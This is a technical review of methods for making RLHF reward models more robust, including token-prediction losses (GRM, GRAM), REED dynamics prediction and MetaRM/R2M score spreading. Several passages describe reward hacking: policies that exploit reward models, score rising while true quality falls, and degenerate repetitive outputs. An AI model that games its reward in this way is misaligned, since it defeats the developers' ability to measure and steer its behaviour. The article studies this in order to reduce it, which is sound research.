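Across the twelve pairings of categories, a classifier trained only on source labels classified 89.9% of target reviews correctly. Adding the first stage alone raised accuracy to 90.8%, and adding both stages raised it to 91.7%. Adversarial training, a relative of DIAL that uses a domain classifier instead of the Wasserstein distance, reduced accuracy from 89.9% to 87.7% and gave less consistent results.

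UDALM made the fewest errors even though it barely reduced the distance between the two categories' features, so its benefit can't have come from making source and target features similar. It also offers a practical way to decide when to stop training without target labels, a problem that alignment doesn't solve. Stopping when the combined loss was lowest gave the same accuracy as the best fixed training length.

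Sentiment is an easy case for this method, though, because a reviewer's wording reveals their opinion. A network can better predict the hidden word "refund" if it has learned to detect that the reviewer is unhappy. Correctness is harder to learn this way because a policy's wrong answer can be worded exactly like a right one.

### Protecting features the model already has

In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) used a token loss for a different purpose, to protect the features that a language model learned in pre-training. A new reward head starts with random weights, so its early gradients can damage those features. With 8,000 preference pairs, an ordinary reward model scored 65.1% on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness from outside its training data, while a model with frozen features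 scored 68.8%. The two were level on MT-Bench, a second outside test. With 40,000 pairs or more, the ordinary model did better than the frozen one.

Their Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) keeps the original language-model head and trains it on the preferred response in each labelled pair:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(y^+ \mid x)\big)\big], \qquad \alpha = 0.01,\; \beta = 0.1$$

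Despite the sigmoid, the second term is close to an ordinary next-token loss with a weight of $\alpha\beta = 0.001$, because the log-probability of a whole response is usually far below zero, where $\log\sigma(z)$ is almost equal to $z$. Yang and colleagues also tried the ordinary loss, and at a weight of 0.001 it did about as well. At a weight of 0.005, with 40,000 pairs, accuracy on HHH-Alignment fell from 80.7% to 72.4%, not far above the 70.3% of a reward model with no token loss.

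They also tried predicting general text (web pages, scientific papers and books) instead of the preferred responses. All the models below started from a two-billion-parameter Gemma and were trained on Unified-Feedback, a large public collection of preference pairs.

| Training pairs | Token loss | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | None | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
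| 400,000 | Preferred responses | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| 400,000 | General text | 73.0 | 79.2 | 74.3 |
| 40,000 | None | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | Preferred responses | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 40,000 | General text | 70.8 | 74.5 | 72.9 |

The gains are largest on out-of-distribution tests and when labels are scarce. With 400,000 preference pairs, training on general text worked as well as training on the responses, so most of the benefit seems to come from preserving what the network learned in pretraining. With 40,000 pairs, the responses worked better than general text on HHH-Alignment. But GRM uses the labels to train only on the preferred responses, so this advantage could come from the labels or from the kind of text.

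Yang and colleagues also tested whether GRM was harder to exploit, using a seven-billion-parameter reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback to provide the gold score. In best-of-n sampling with up to 405 responses, seven-billion-parameter GRM raised the gold score by about 1.5, compared with about 0.5 for the ordinary reward model. In PPO with no KL penalty, the gold score began to fall early in training with the ordinary reward models but kept rising with GRM. This is good evidence that a token loss can reduce overoptimization, even when the reward model is not trained on the current policy's responses.

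The motivation for GRM's loss is a game in which the reward model trains against the policy that gains most from its scores. Solving the game gives a token loss on the policy implied by the reward function. GRM instead applies the loss to a separate language-model head, which shares features with the reward head but doesn't determine the reward. The game gives a reason the loss might help, but it doesn't explain the results.

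The benefit also depends on the model. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) added the GRM loss to two Llama reward models and tested them on RewardBench, a public benchmark. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 74.1% to 77.4%, but the 3-billion-parameter model fell from 72.8% to 71.2%.

### Writing both responses

The reward model in GRAM has no reward head. It is a language model that reads a prompt and two responses and generates "A" or "B" to say which is better, and the probability of that letter serves as the score. Before it sees any labels, it learns to write both responses itself:

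$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(y_a \mid x) + \log \pi(y_b \mid x, y_a)\big]$$

The second term trains the model to write the second response after reading the first. Wang and colleagues argue that this gives the model general knowledge of how responses relate to each other, which makes the later comparison easier to learn.

Pre-training used 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback with the labels removed, and fine-tuning used labelled pairs from the same collection. The two stages appear to have used the same pairs. If so, pre-training added no responses beyond those in the fine-tuning data.

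On RewardBench, the eight-billion-parameter GRAM scored 85.1%, compared with 80.0% for a generative reward model that had only the second stage. Part of this lead comes from label smoothing, which discourages overconfident predictions during fine-tuning. In the ablation, removing pre-training lowered the score by 3.9 points, and removing only the loss on the second response lowered it by 1.9. At three billion parameters, pre-training added 3.3 points without label smoothing and 3.4 with it.

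Another experiment varied the subject of the unlabelled text. Each model was trained on 5,000 labelled pairs to judge summaries, and all but the first had been pre-trained on 100,000 unlabelled pairs.

| Unlabelled pairs used in pre-training | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 |
| General, with summaries filtered out | 67.4 |
| General, including summaries | 71.6 |
| Summaries only | 74.7 |

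Text from the target task added 7.3 points over text from other tasks, which is the best evidence in these studies that coverage matters. But pre-training without any summaries had already added 10.9 points, so much of the benefit may come from practice at handling a prompt with two long responses, whatever their topic.

Wang and colleagues also report that a model with pre-training but no preference labels ranked responses comparably well when they forced it to choose. The pre-training loss contains no information about which response is better, so it cannot have taught the model to prefer good ones. The ability presumably came from the instruction-tuned Llama model they started with, but they do not report that model's score.

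The second term of the loss would probably be less useful on policy samples. As with RLP's paired views, the policy generates the two responses separately, so the first doesn't help predict the second once the network has learned the policy's response distribution. The first response could still help while the network is learning that distribution, but as its predictions improve, the loss approaches that of predicting each response on its own.

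GRAM also did well as a training signal. After PPO, a policy trained against it won 12.6% of comparisons with a strong reference model, compared with 8.8% for a policy trained against a generative reward model with standard label smoothing and no pre-training. In best-of-n sampling with up to 244 responses, gold scores eventually fell for the baselines but not for GRAM. Wang and colleagues plot a learned score beside the gold score, but it comes from a separate reward model, so the graph does not show how much GRAM's own score could rise without a real improvement.

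Later the same year, the group's *GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2025) replaced response prediction with self-training. The reward model labels unlabelled pairs, then learns from those labels together with written justifications. GRAM-R² scored 85.7% on another benchmark, RM-Bench, where two versions of GRAM scored 68.3% and 69.9%. The comparison is uneven because the models had different starting points and GRAM-R² learned from about a million labelled pairs. A generative reward model trained only on those labels scored 79.2%.

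### A test in which token prediction did harm

Wu and Choudhury compared DIAL with a next-token prediction loss on the unlabelled target text, which they adapted from UDALM, and with GRM's token loss on the labelled preferred responses. The figures below are accuracies in percent, except those for the essays, which are rank correlations with human scores.

| Setting | No token loss | Target text | Labelled responses |
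|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy posts, legal advice | 71 | 70 | 71 |
| Noisy posts, science | 63 | 61 | 61 |
| Noisy posts, simple explanations | 67 | 63 | 64 |
| Ten labelled examples | 84.5 | 73.3 | 74.8 |
| Other languages, average of nine tests | 62.1 | 61.7 | 60.9 |
| Long essays | 0.508 | 0.558 | 0.562 |

Next-token prediction on target text lowered accuracy on all three kinds of noisy post, although the one-point drop on legal advice is within the variation between runs. The eleven-point drop with ten labelled examples is nearly seven standard errors. Results across languages were mixed, with improvements in five tests, declines in three and no change in one. On legal advice, accuracy rose by four points in Korean and Chinese and fell by seven in Thai. Essays were the exception, as both token losses helped and matched DIAL on rank correlation.

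The last two columns are close in every row, which suggests that the choice of text made little difference. With ten labelled examples, the target text was 130,000 unlabelled responses, while the labelled text was only ten preferred answers repeated many times. The extra responses brought no detectable benefit. The harm seems to come from how the token loss and the preference loss interacted.

### Why the results disagree

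The weight of the token loss is one likely cause. In GRM, a weight five times too large removed most of the gain on HHH-Alignment. Wu and Choudhury do not report the weights they used for the two token losses. They also lowered DIAL's learning rate in the ten-example setting to keep training stable, but do not mention a similar adjustment for the methods they compared it with.

A badly chosen loss weight would do more damage with only ten labelled pairs. A network soon learns to rank ten pairs by a wide margin, and once the preferred response leads by five points, the Bradley–Terry gradient is less than 1% of its maximum. Text is never fully predictable, so the token loss keeps changing the network. Nearly all later changes to the features then come from the token loss, and only ten pairs are available to preserve the ranking. The GRM experiments did not test training sets this small; their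 smallest had 8,000 pairs.

The methods also differ in when they predict tokens. GRAM finishes predicting responses before preference training begins, so preference training makes the final changes to the features. *Effective Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Adversarially Trained Language Models* (2020) describes an older method with the same order, in which masked prediction on source and target text comes before the labelled task. UDALM predicts tokens both before and during labelled training, and each stage added about a point. Wu and Choudhury tested only the simultaneous version, in which the two losses compete throughout.

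More unlabelled data generally helped in the other studies. GRAM's accuracy rose most between zero and 200,000 unlabelled pairs, and UDALM improved with more target reviews. But a shortage of text can't explain the ten-example result, because 130,000 responses were available.

Wu and Choudhury attribute the result on the noisy posts to Gemma's pre-training, which already included plenty of noisy internet text. BERT was pre-trained on Wikipedia and books, so product reviews were less familiar to it. Familiarity could explain why the loss did not help Gemma, but then accuracy should have stayed about the same, and on one set of posts it fell by four points.

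### How much policy samples would add

Policy samples would be more familiar still, because developers often build the reward model and the policy from the same language model. Suppose the reward model's network still predicts text exactly as the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does. Its average next-token loss on responses from the policy $\pi$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] = H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

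Training cannot reduce the entropy $H$, which comes from the policy's own randomness. The network can learn only the KL divergence, the same drift that RLHF penalizes. If the divergence is 10 over a response of 200 tokens, training can reduce the loss by at most 0.05 per token. A policy that has drifted further would give the network more to learn.

A network trained to predict the policy's text would mostly learn which responses the old reward model scored highly, including those it scored highly by mistake. This is because, by the identity behind POLAR, the old reward model's scores determine how a fully optimized policy's probabilities differ from the reference model's. Features that register the policy's new tendencies could still be useful, since the reward head can't penalize a tendency that the features don't record. But the head can learn which tendencies to penalize only from labelled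 pairs.

The loss also gives little weight to some of the worst outputs. In examples from Yang and colleagues, policies trained against groups of reward models repeated the same few words for most of a response. Such text is very easy to predict after the first few repetitions, so it contributes almost nothing to the loss.

None of these studies ran token prediction on samples from the current policy. UDALM used product reviews, GRM and GRAM used responses from existing preference datasets, and GRAM-R² took its unlabelled data from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer website. Wu and Choudhury collected fresh policy samples in their reinforcement learning experiment, but they compared DIAL only with a fixed reward model. Replacing DIAL with next-token prediction, on the same samples and schedule, would have tested this use of token prediction directly.

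## Predicting the next state in control tasks: the REED method

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2023) trained reward models to predict the next state in robot simulations, using the policy's own unlabelled experience. They introduced this method, Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics (REED), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*. While a network that predicts a policy's next token mostly learns what that policy tends to write, the next state in a simulation also depends on physics, so a network that predicts it has to learn what the robot's actions do.

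At each step, the simulated robot is in a state $s_t$, such as the positions and speeds of its joints, takes an action $a_t$, and ends up in a new state $s_{t+1}$. These three make up a transition. A labeller compares two clips of at most 50 steps. The reward model scores each step separately, and the Bradley–Terry loss compares the clips' total scores.

### Predicting features instead of raw states

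One small network encodes the state and another encodes the action. A third combines the two encodings into the features $h_t$, from which the reward head computes the step's score. A second linear layer, $G$, uses the same features to predict the encoding of the next state:

$$z_t = f_s(s_t), \qquad h_t = f_{sa}\big(z_t, f_a(a_t)\big), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = G\,h_t$$

The target $z_{t+1}$ describes the next state but not the next action. In an earlier workshop paper, *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald (2022) explain that including the next action would make the reward function depend on the policy.

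The prediction and the target each pass through a further small layer, which gives $\hat y_{t+1}$ and $y_{t+1}$. REED then compares them with one of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distil}} = -\cos\big(\hat y_{t+1}, \mathrm{sg}(y_{t+1})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}} = -\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(\hat y_{t+1}, \mathrm{sg}(y_{t+1}))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k}\exp\big(\cos(y_{t+1}, \hat y_k)/\tau\big)}$$

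The distillation loss makes the prediction point in the same direction as the target. The contrastive loss is a form of InfoNCE that uses predictions for other transitions in the batch as the negatives.

Training with the distillation loss can collapse, giving every state the same encoding. Two measures make this less likely. The stop-gradient operation $\mathrm{sg}$ treats the target as a constant, so training moves the prediction towards the target and never the reverse. The prediction also passes through one more layer than the target does. The distillation version still collapsed on tasks where a robot arm handles objects, but the contrastive version did not. States in those tasks barely differ, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9.

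A short calculation shows why predicting the next state might help a reward model. Suppose the true reward depends on the outcome of an action and is linear in the next state's encoding, with weights $w$. If the prediction is accurate, then

$$r = \langle w, z_{t+1}\rangle = \langle w, G h_t\rangle = \langle G^\top w, h_t\rangle$$

so a linear reward head on $h_t$ can represent the reward exactly. The unlabelled transitions have already taught the network what actions do, and the labels only have to identify which outcomes people want. If two different leg movements move the robot forward equally well, a label on one can also inform the score of the other.

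### Alternating with preference labels

REED extends existing methods, mainly PEBBLE, that train a policy and a reward model together. Training pauses for a labelling session every 20,000 steps on two of the three walking and running tasks, and every 30,000 on the third. In each session, the encoder first trains on all the transitions collected so far. Three copies of the reward model then score candidate clips, and the labeller compares the pairs on which the copies disagree most. The reward model trains on these labels, and the policy resumes learning from the updated scores.

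A budget of 50 labels means five comparisons in each of ten sessions. The labelled clips contain at most 5,000 steps, but by the tenth session the policy has taken about 200,000. The self-supervised loss lets the encoder use all of the policy's steps.

Metcalf and colleagues tested three locomotion tasks (a two-legged walker, a four-legged walker and a running cheetah) with budgets of 50 to 2,000 labels, and robot-arm tasks, such as pressing a button, with 2,500 to 20,000 labels. The labels came from six programs that had access to the true reward. One was always correct. Each of the other five had a different flaw: skipping some comparisons, ignoring small differences, giving extra weight to the end of a clip, choosing at random in close cases, or getting 10% of comparisons wrong. Each result is an average over ten random seeds.

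### What the percentages refer to

The main measure is the true reward a policy earns, divided by the true reward earned by a policy trained on the true reward. This ratio is averaged over all of training, so a score of 66% could mean a mediocre final policy or a good one that learned slowly. The figures below are for the labeller that is always correct.

| Task | PEBBLE, 50 labels | REED distillation, 50 | REED contrastive, 50 | PEBBLE, 500 labels |
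|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 21 | 66 | 62 | 74 |
| Four-legged walker | 38 | 65 | 83 | 56 |
| Cheetah | 35 | 63 | 70 | 86 |

The paper's abstract names all three tasks, then reports that REED recovers "83% and 66%" of the true-reward policy's performance, against 38% and 21%. The first comparison is for the four-legged walker with the contrastive loss, and the second is for the two-legged walker with the distillation loss. However, the main results table lists 31% for contrastive REED on the four-legged walker and 83% for a rival method, MRN. These two entries appear to be swapped, because both the appendix and the workshop paper list 83% for REED.

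With 50 labels each, the better version of REED beat PEBBLE by 35 to 45 points, which is more than three standard errors on every task. The abstract also claims that REED with 50 labels does as well as existing methods with 500, but the results only partly support this. The claim holds against PEBBLE on the four-legged walker, and the difference on the two-legged walker is small enough that it could be due to chance. On the cheetah, REED with 50 labels was 16 points behind PEBBLE with 500. Two other methods, MRN and RUNE, reached 110% on the four-legged walker with 500 labels, well above REED's 83%.

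The gains were smaller with PrefPPO, which trains the policy with PPO, the algorithm used in the RLP and DIAL experiments. With 50 labels, the two-legged walker improved from 51% to 58% and the cheetah got slightly worse, though the four-legged walker improved by at least 22 percentage points. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to slow learning, which left the encoder with less varied transitions.

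The REED paper also says that the method helps most when some labels are wrong, but its results for the labeller that gets 10% of comparisons wrong don't support this on the walking tasks. With 50 labels from that labeller, contrastive REED improved the four-legged walker by only 9 points, compared with 45 when every label was correct. Better features can spread a label's influence to similar behaviour, even when the label is wrong. Human labels, such as those Stiennon and colleagues collected, are often noisier than this labeller's.

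### Was it the dynamics?

Metcalf and colleagues tested whether any extra training on policy data would have helped as much, using camera images in place of joint positions. The control used the same images from the policy but trained the encoder to match each image with an altered copy of it, which teaches it nothing about what actions do. The table averages results over five label budgets, from 50 to 1,000.

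| Task, from images | PEBBLE | Matching images to altered copies | REED distillation | REED contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 9 | 20 | 43 | 46 |
| Four-legged walker | 29 | 50 | 64 | 66 |
| Cheetah | 2 | 9 | 10 | 14 |

Training on the policy's images helped even without predicting dynamics, but predicting the next state helped more, particularly on the two walkers. RLP and DIAL have no comparable control experiment. The comparison is imperfect because the image task trained only the state encoder, while REED also trained the layers that combine states and actions. No run trained the encoder on another policy's transitions, so the experiment can't show how much it matters that the data came from the current policy.

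A second control kept REED's network design but dropped its self-supervised loss. The design alone made little difference on the two walkers. On the robot-arm tasks, it did better than contrastive REED in six of eight combinations of task and budget, averaged over the labellers. Most of REED's apparent benefit on these tasks could therefore come from encoding states and actions separately.

### Reusing the frozen reward model

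In the Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, a frozen reward model did not significantly help a new agent in any game. Metcalf and colleagues ran a similar test on the locomotion tasks, where they froze a reward model trained with distillation REED and used it to train a new policy from scratch. On the four-legged walker, with at least 200 labels, the new policy matched or beat the one that had trained alongside the reward model. On the two-legged walker, it usually did slightly worse.

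The result is encouraging because the reward model received no new labels while the second policy trained. But frozen PEBBLE reward models without REED also trained usable policies, so these tasks may be harder to exploit than Atari games. The paper plots the true reward but not the learned reward, so the extent of any exploitation is unknown.

The paper also does not report preference accuracy, although the true reward would have made this easy to measure. One training choice suggests that the two objectives can conflict. On a task where the arm sweeps an object into a hole, Metcalf and colleagues trained the encoder at only every fifth reward update, because more frequent training risked making preference predictions less accurate.

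### Later work in control

In *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, Verma and Metcalf (2024) used a dynamics model to supply targets for the reward model's scores rather than to shape its features. They trained a separate transformer on the policy's transitions to predict the next state, and measured its attention to each earlier step. The reward model then learned to give steps that received more attention a larger share of the clip's total score. Policies recovered about 20% more reward on robot-arm tasks and 15% more on locomotion.

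In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used a fixed collection of unlabelled transitions to learn features that predict which states a policy will visit over the long run, not only the next one. A single vector in the feature space specifies the task, and they infer that vector from preference pairs without a separate reward model. Cutting the labels from 2,000 pairs to 200 lowered performance by only about 10% on the four-legged tasks. When they instead fitted an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model and used its scores for fine-tuning, the average return on four walker tasks was 601, compared with 795 when they inferred the vector directly from preferences.

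The transitions came from exploratory agents. In a task where a point has to reach one of four corners, the method scored 927 for one corner and 6 for another. Yang, Hsu and colleagues attribute the low score partly to how rarely the agents visited that region.

*ACWM-RM* (Hong, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest figures on reward model accuracy. Its policy is a video generator that predicts what a robot's camera will see after a series of commands. The reward model judges whether a video looks right and follows the commands. It first learns to predict the features of the next frame in real robot videos, then trains on 506,300 automatically labelled pairs.

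The first stage raised the share of generated video pairs that the reward model ranked correctly from 62.0% to 88.6%. On real videos the improvement was smaller, from 85.0% to 91.6%. With the first stage but no labelled pairs of generated videos, the reward model ranked only 71.8% of generated pairs correctly. Learning the dynamics helped most when the reward model also had labels for the kind of output it was judging. The full reward model also made the generator follow commands more closely, while three other rewards made it follow them less closely.

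Few papers compare their methods with REED. *SENIOR* (2025), *PB²* (2025) and *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) introduce newer methods that learn from preferences or ratings during training, and their experiments include PEBBLE and several of its descendants but not REED. Some evidence also suggests that the benefit of next-state prediction depends on the task. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) added next-state prediction to a critic, the network that estimates a policy's future reward, and found that the effect varied widely between environments. It suggests that the extra loss helps when the reward carries little information and might hurt when the reward is already sufficient.

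### Why text is different

REED's experiments have two advantages over most of the language studies. The unlabelled data come from the current policy and grow as it changes, and the gold reward is known exactly, so no judge model can distort the results. However, the results are hard to transfer to RLHF on a fixed preference dataset, which lacks the correction that REED gets from new labels on the policy's recent behaviour for much of training.

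The reward in a locomotion task depends on physical quantities such as speed and height. A network must represent these quantities to predict the next state, so predicting the state and predicting the reward require much of the same information. Predicting the next word of an answer has no such connection to judging whether the answer is correct.

The main obstacle is that text has no physics to learn. If the state is the prompt plus the response so far, and the action is the next token, then the next state is the old text with that token added. In a decoder, the features computed after reading the token describe both the state–action pair and the next state:

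$$h(s_t, a_t) = h(s_{t+1})$$

A layer that copies its input would predict the next state perfectly, so the reward model would learn nothing from the task. Hiding the token makes the task harder, but the network then has to predict what the policy will write. This is next-token prediction in feature space, and it makes the task depend on the policy again, which REED's design avoids.

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) reports similar small-scale experiments with policies instead of reward models. The policies worked on symbol sequences in which a hidden state determined the reward. Predicting the next symbol didn't help on two simple tasks and sometimes lowered the reward. On a harder task, the policy saw an extra symbol that revealed the hidden state 10% of the time. Predicting that symbol raised reward on unfamiliar sequences from 0.61 to 0.80, although on ordinary sequences most of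 the benefit came from just seeing the symbol. A language model that runs code or searches the web is closer to the harder task, because a command doesn't contain its own output. Predicting whether an edit will make a program's tests pass could teach a reward model something about the edit's quality.

For ordinary text, the nearest counterpart predicts the reward model's own score. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) trains the score after each token to match the score of the finished response:

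$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big(r(x, y_{0..k}) - \mathrm{sg}[r(x,y)]\big)^2$$

The best solution gives each unfinished response the average final score of its possible continuations. Training this way needs no labels beyond those that trained the reward model, so a developer could apply it to policy samples. But the target comes from the reward model itself, rather than from a simulator as in REED. If the reward model overrates a finished response, the loss trains it to overrate the unfinished versions too.

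## Spreading the scores of policy samples: MetaRM and R2M

Most of the methods so far use policy samples to shape the features, but learn the scores from labelled pairs alone. MetaRM and R2M (Real-Time Aligned Reward Model) use the samples to change the scores too. Both aim to make the reward model give clearly different scores to different responses to the same prompt, even though nobody has labelled which response should score higher. This is nearly the reverse of RLP's multi-view loss, which makes the encodings of such responses more alike.

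### Scores that bunch together

Wang and colleagues first described MetaRM in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, alongside their contrastive losses. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) then studied it separately in *MetaRM*. They drew two responses from the policy for each of 1,000 prompts and recorded the difference between the two scores. As PPO training went on, the variance of these differences fell, until most pairs had nearly equal scores. They conclude that the reward model was losing its ability to tell the policy's responses apart.

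But the responses may have become more alike. Dou, Liu and colleagues, in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, the later conference version, measured how similar each model's responses were to one another in wording and meaning. On harmlessness prompts, the similarity score rose from 0.07 before reinforcement learning to 0.47 after ordinary PPO, and on helpfulness prompts from 0.04 to 0.29. Even a perfect reward model would give more similar scores to more similar responses, so the narrowing doesn't show that the reward model had become less accurate.

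Whatever the cause, bunched scores slow reinforcement learning down. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to one policy's responses to a prompt. They prove that the time policy gradient needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount satisfies

$$t \;\ge\; C \cdot \big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}$$

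where $C$ depends on the policy, the KL penalty and the size of the gain. Cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum time. The bound applies to the gold reward as well as the learned one, and the reward model's accuracy doesn't appear in it.

Razin and colleagues showed the same effect in an experiment where they squeezed together the scores of their gold reward model without changing the order. The squeezed model ranked every pair correctly, yet a policy trained against it gained gold reward much more slowly than policies trained against reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of policy samples correctly. This supports spreading scores out, provided they are in roughly the right order.

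### MetaRM: a temporary step apart

To measure how far apart the scores are, MetaRM draws $k$ responses $s_1, \dots, s_k$ to one prompt and computes what Dou and colleagues call the difference loss:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \frac{2}{k^2} \sum_{i<j} \sigma\big(|r_\theta(x, s_i) - r_\theta(x, s_j)|\big)$$

A higher value of $\mathcal{J}$ is better, despite the name. The experiments use five responses per prompt, so $\mathcal{J}$ is 0.4 when all the scores are equal and approaches 0.8 as they move apart.

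Each training step has two halves. The first takes a gradient ascent step on $\mathcal{J}$, which gives temporary parameters $\theta'$. The second computes the Bradley–Terry gradient on human preference pairs at $\theta'$, but uses it to update the original parameters:

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\,\nabla \mathcal{J}(\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(\theta')$$

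MetaRM then discards $\theta'$, so the policy samples affect the reward model's parameters only by setting the point at which MetaRM computes the gradient from the labelled pairs.

Dou and colleagues explain the effect with a first-order approximation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(\theta') \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(\theta) + \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(\theta) \cdot \nabla\mathcal{J}(\theta)$$

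The extra term measures how similar the two gradients are. In the MetaRM paper's interpretation, the reward model learns more from a labelled pair when doing so would also spread the policy samples' scores, and less when the two aims conflict. It would then learn mainly those distinctions in the labelled data that also separate the policy's current responses.

With fixed features, and contrary to this reading, MetaRM learns less from a labelled pair that agrees with spreading and more from a pair whose lead spreading would reduce. The Bradley–Terry loss weights each pair's gradient by $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the preferred response's lead in score. Suppose two labelled pairs each have a lead of 1, so each has a weight of 0.27. If the ascent step raises the first pair's lead to 1.2 and lowers the second's to 0.8, their weights at $\theta'$ are 0.23 and 0.31. The first pair gets less weight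 because the ascent step has made it look better learned.

MetaRM would then protect the labelled rankings, but it wouldn't by itself spread the scores. When the features train too, their gradients also change between $\theta$ and $\theta'$, and the similarity reading might hold for that part of the update. Score differences between policy samples did widen in practice. Most fell in the lowest fifth of the range under an ordinary reward model, but they were more spread out under MetaRM.

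### Three or four good rounds

Dou and colleagues alternated between retraining the reward model with MetaRM and training the policy with PPO. Each round used fresh policy samples and the same human labels. They started from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and used GPT-4 to compare each round's policy with the fine-tuned model they had before reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the new policy won, with ties counted separately.

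| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 39 | 51 |
| 2 | 65 | 62 | 55 |
| 3 | 69 | 73 | 67 |
| 4 | 64 | 67 | 78 |
| 5 | – | – | 72 |

The win rate dropped after round three on the two dialogue tasks and after round four on summarization. With 100 prompts per comparison, the standard error on each figure is around 4 or 5 points, so none of these drops is convincing alone. Human judges also preferred the best round to the next one on all three tasks, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But the experiments stopped at the first drop, which partly guaranteed that the best round would be followed by a worse one.

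The training curves suggest that the decline was real. In the fourth round on dialogue, the learned reward kept growing while the win rate fell and the perplexity, a measure of how predictable text is, began to fluctuate. Dou and colleagues say that the reward may no longer be reliable at this stage. Although the method needs no new labels for training, they say they need GPT-4 or human evaluation to know when to stop.

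The best MetaRM policies also beat ordinary PPO. GPT-4 preferred MetaRM on 54% of harmlessness prompts and PPO on 15%. On helpfulness prompts, it preferred MetaRM on 65% and PPO on 5%. However, these MetaRM policies came from the third round, and the PPO baseline appears to have had only one round. In the first round, MetaRM's reward curve nearly matched PPO's. A baseline with three rounds of PPO and an ordinary reward model would show how much of the lead came from MetaRM rather than from the extra training.

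This control is even more important because Dou and colleagues found that win rates barely changed when they varied the size of the ascent step, $\eta$, over a tenfold range. They present this as stability, but it could also mean that the ascent step had little effect and repeated training produced most of the gain.

A second experiment used prompts from datasets that the reward model's labels didn't cover. MetaRM's policy beat ordinary PPO by 39% to 18% on helpfulness and 40% to 26% on harmlessness, and the rest were ties. These smaller leads may be closer to what the method adds on its own.

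Dou and colleagues report the reward model's accuracy only on held-out pairs from the original preference data, where MetaRM and ordinary training did about equally well. They show that MetaRM spreads the scores of the policy's responses more widely, but they didn't test whether it gives the better responses higher scores.

### R2M: features borrowed from the policy

R2M, by Huang and colleagues, freezes the language model inside the reward model and takes new features from the policy. They justified this partly by comparing hidden states for preferred and rejected responses. They also sorted policy samples by hand into normal responses and responses that exploited the reward model. The average similarity between hidden states was 0.75 among normal responses, 0.67 among exploiting ones, and 0.45 between the two groups. The policy's hidden states therefore seem to contain some information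 about exploitation. Nobody checked whether the reward model's own hidden states contain the same information. If they do, taking features from the policy would be unnecessary.

A small attention module combines the two sources. Let $h$ be the reward model's usual feature vector and $P$ the policy's last-layer hidden states, with one row per token. Then

$$\hat{h} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(hW_q)(PW_k)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) P\,W_v W_o, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = \omega\, h + (1-\omega)\,\hat{h}$$

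This cross-attention module compares $h$ with the policy's state at every token and averages those states, giving more weight to the ones that match better. The $W$ matrices are learned, and $d$ is the module's internal width. The weight $\omega$ starts at one and falls to a minimum of 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the policy, so the original features always get more weight than those from the policy. The reward head then takes $h_{\text{new}}$ as input.

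R2M adapts to policy drift through the policy's hidden states, which change as the policy changes, even for the same text. As a side effect, the same answer can get different scores depending on which policy processes it, although a person's opinion of the answer would stay the same.

Huang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, which bounds the ordinary reward model's error by $C + D$ and R2M's by $\sqrt{1-\gamma}\,C + D$. Here $D$ grows with the policy's drift, and $\gamma$ is the average cosine similarity between the combined features and ideal ones. R2M has the smaller upper bound whenever $\gamma$ is positive. But a smaller upper bound doesn't imply a smaller error, and one would want an experiment to establish whether $\gamma$ is positive.

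### Training on its own scores

After each policy update, R2M trains the attention module and the reward head on the responses used in that update. From the responses to each prompt (eight in the dialogue experiments), it takes the highest-scoring one as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, then applies the Bradley–Terry loss. R2M takes these labels from the reward model's scores alone, whereas RLP's synthetic-preference variant relies on the most common answer.

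A second loss uses all eight scores. R2M standardizes them by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, turns the results into probabilities with a softmax, and minimizes the entropy of those probabilities:

$$z_j = \frac{r_j - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}, \qquad p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}} = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

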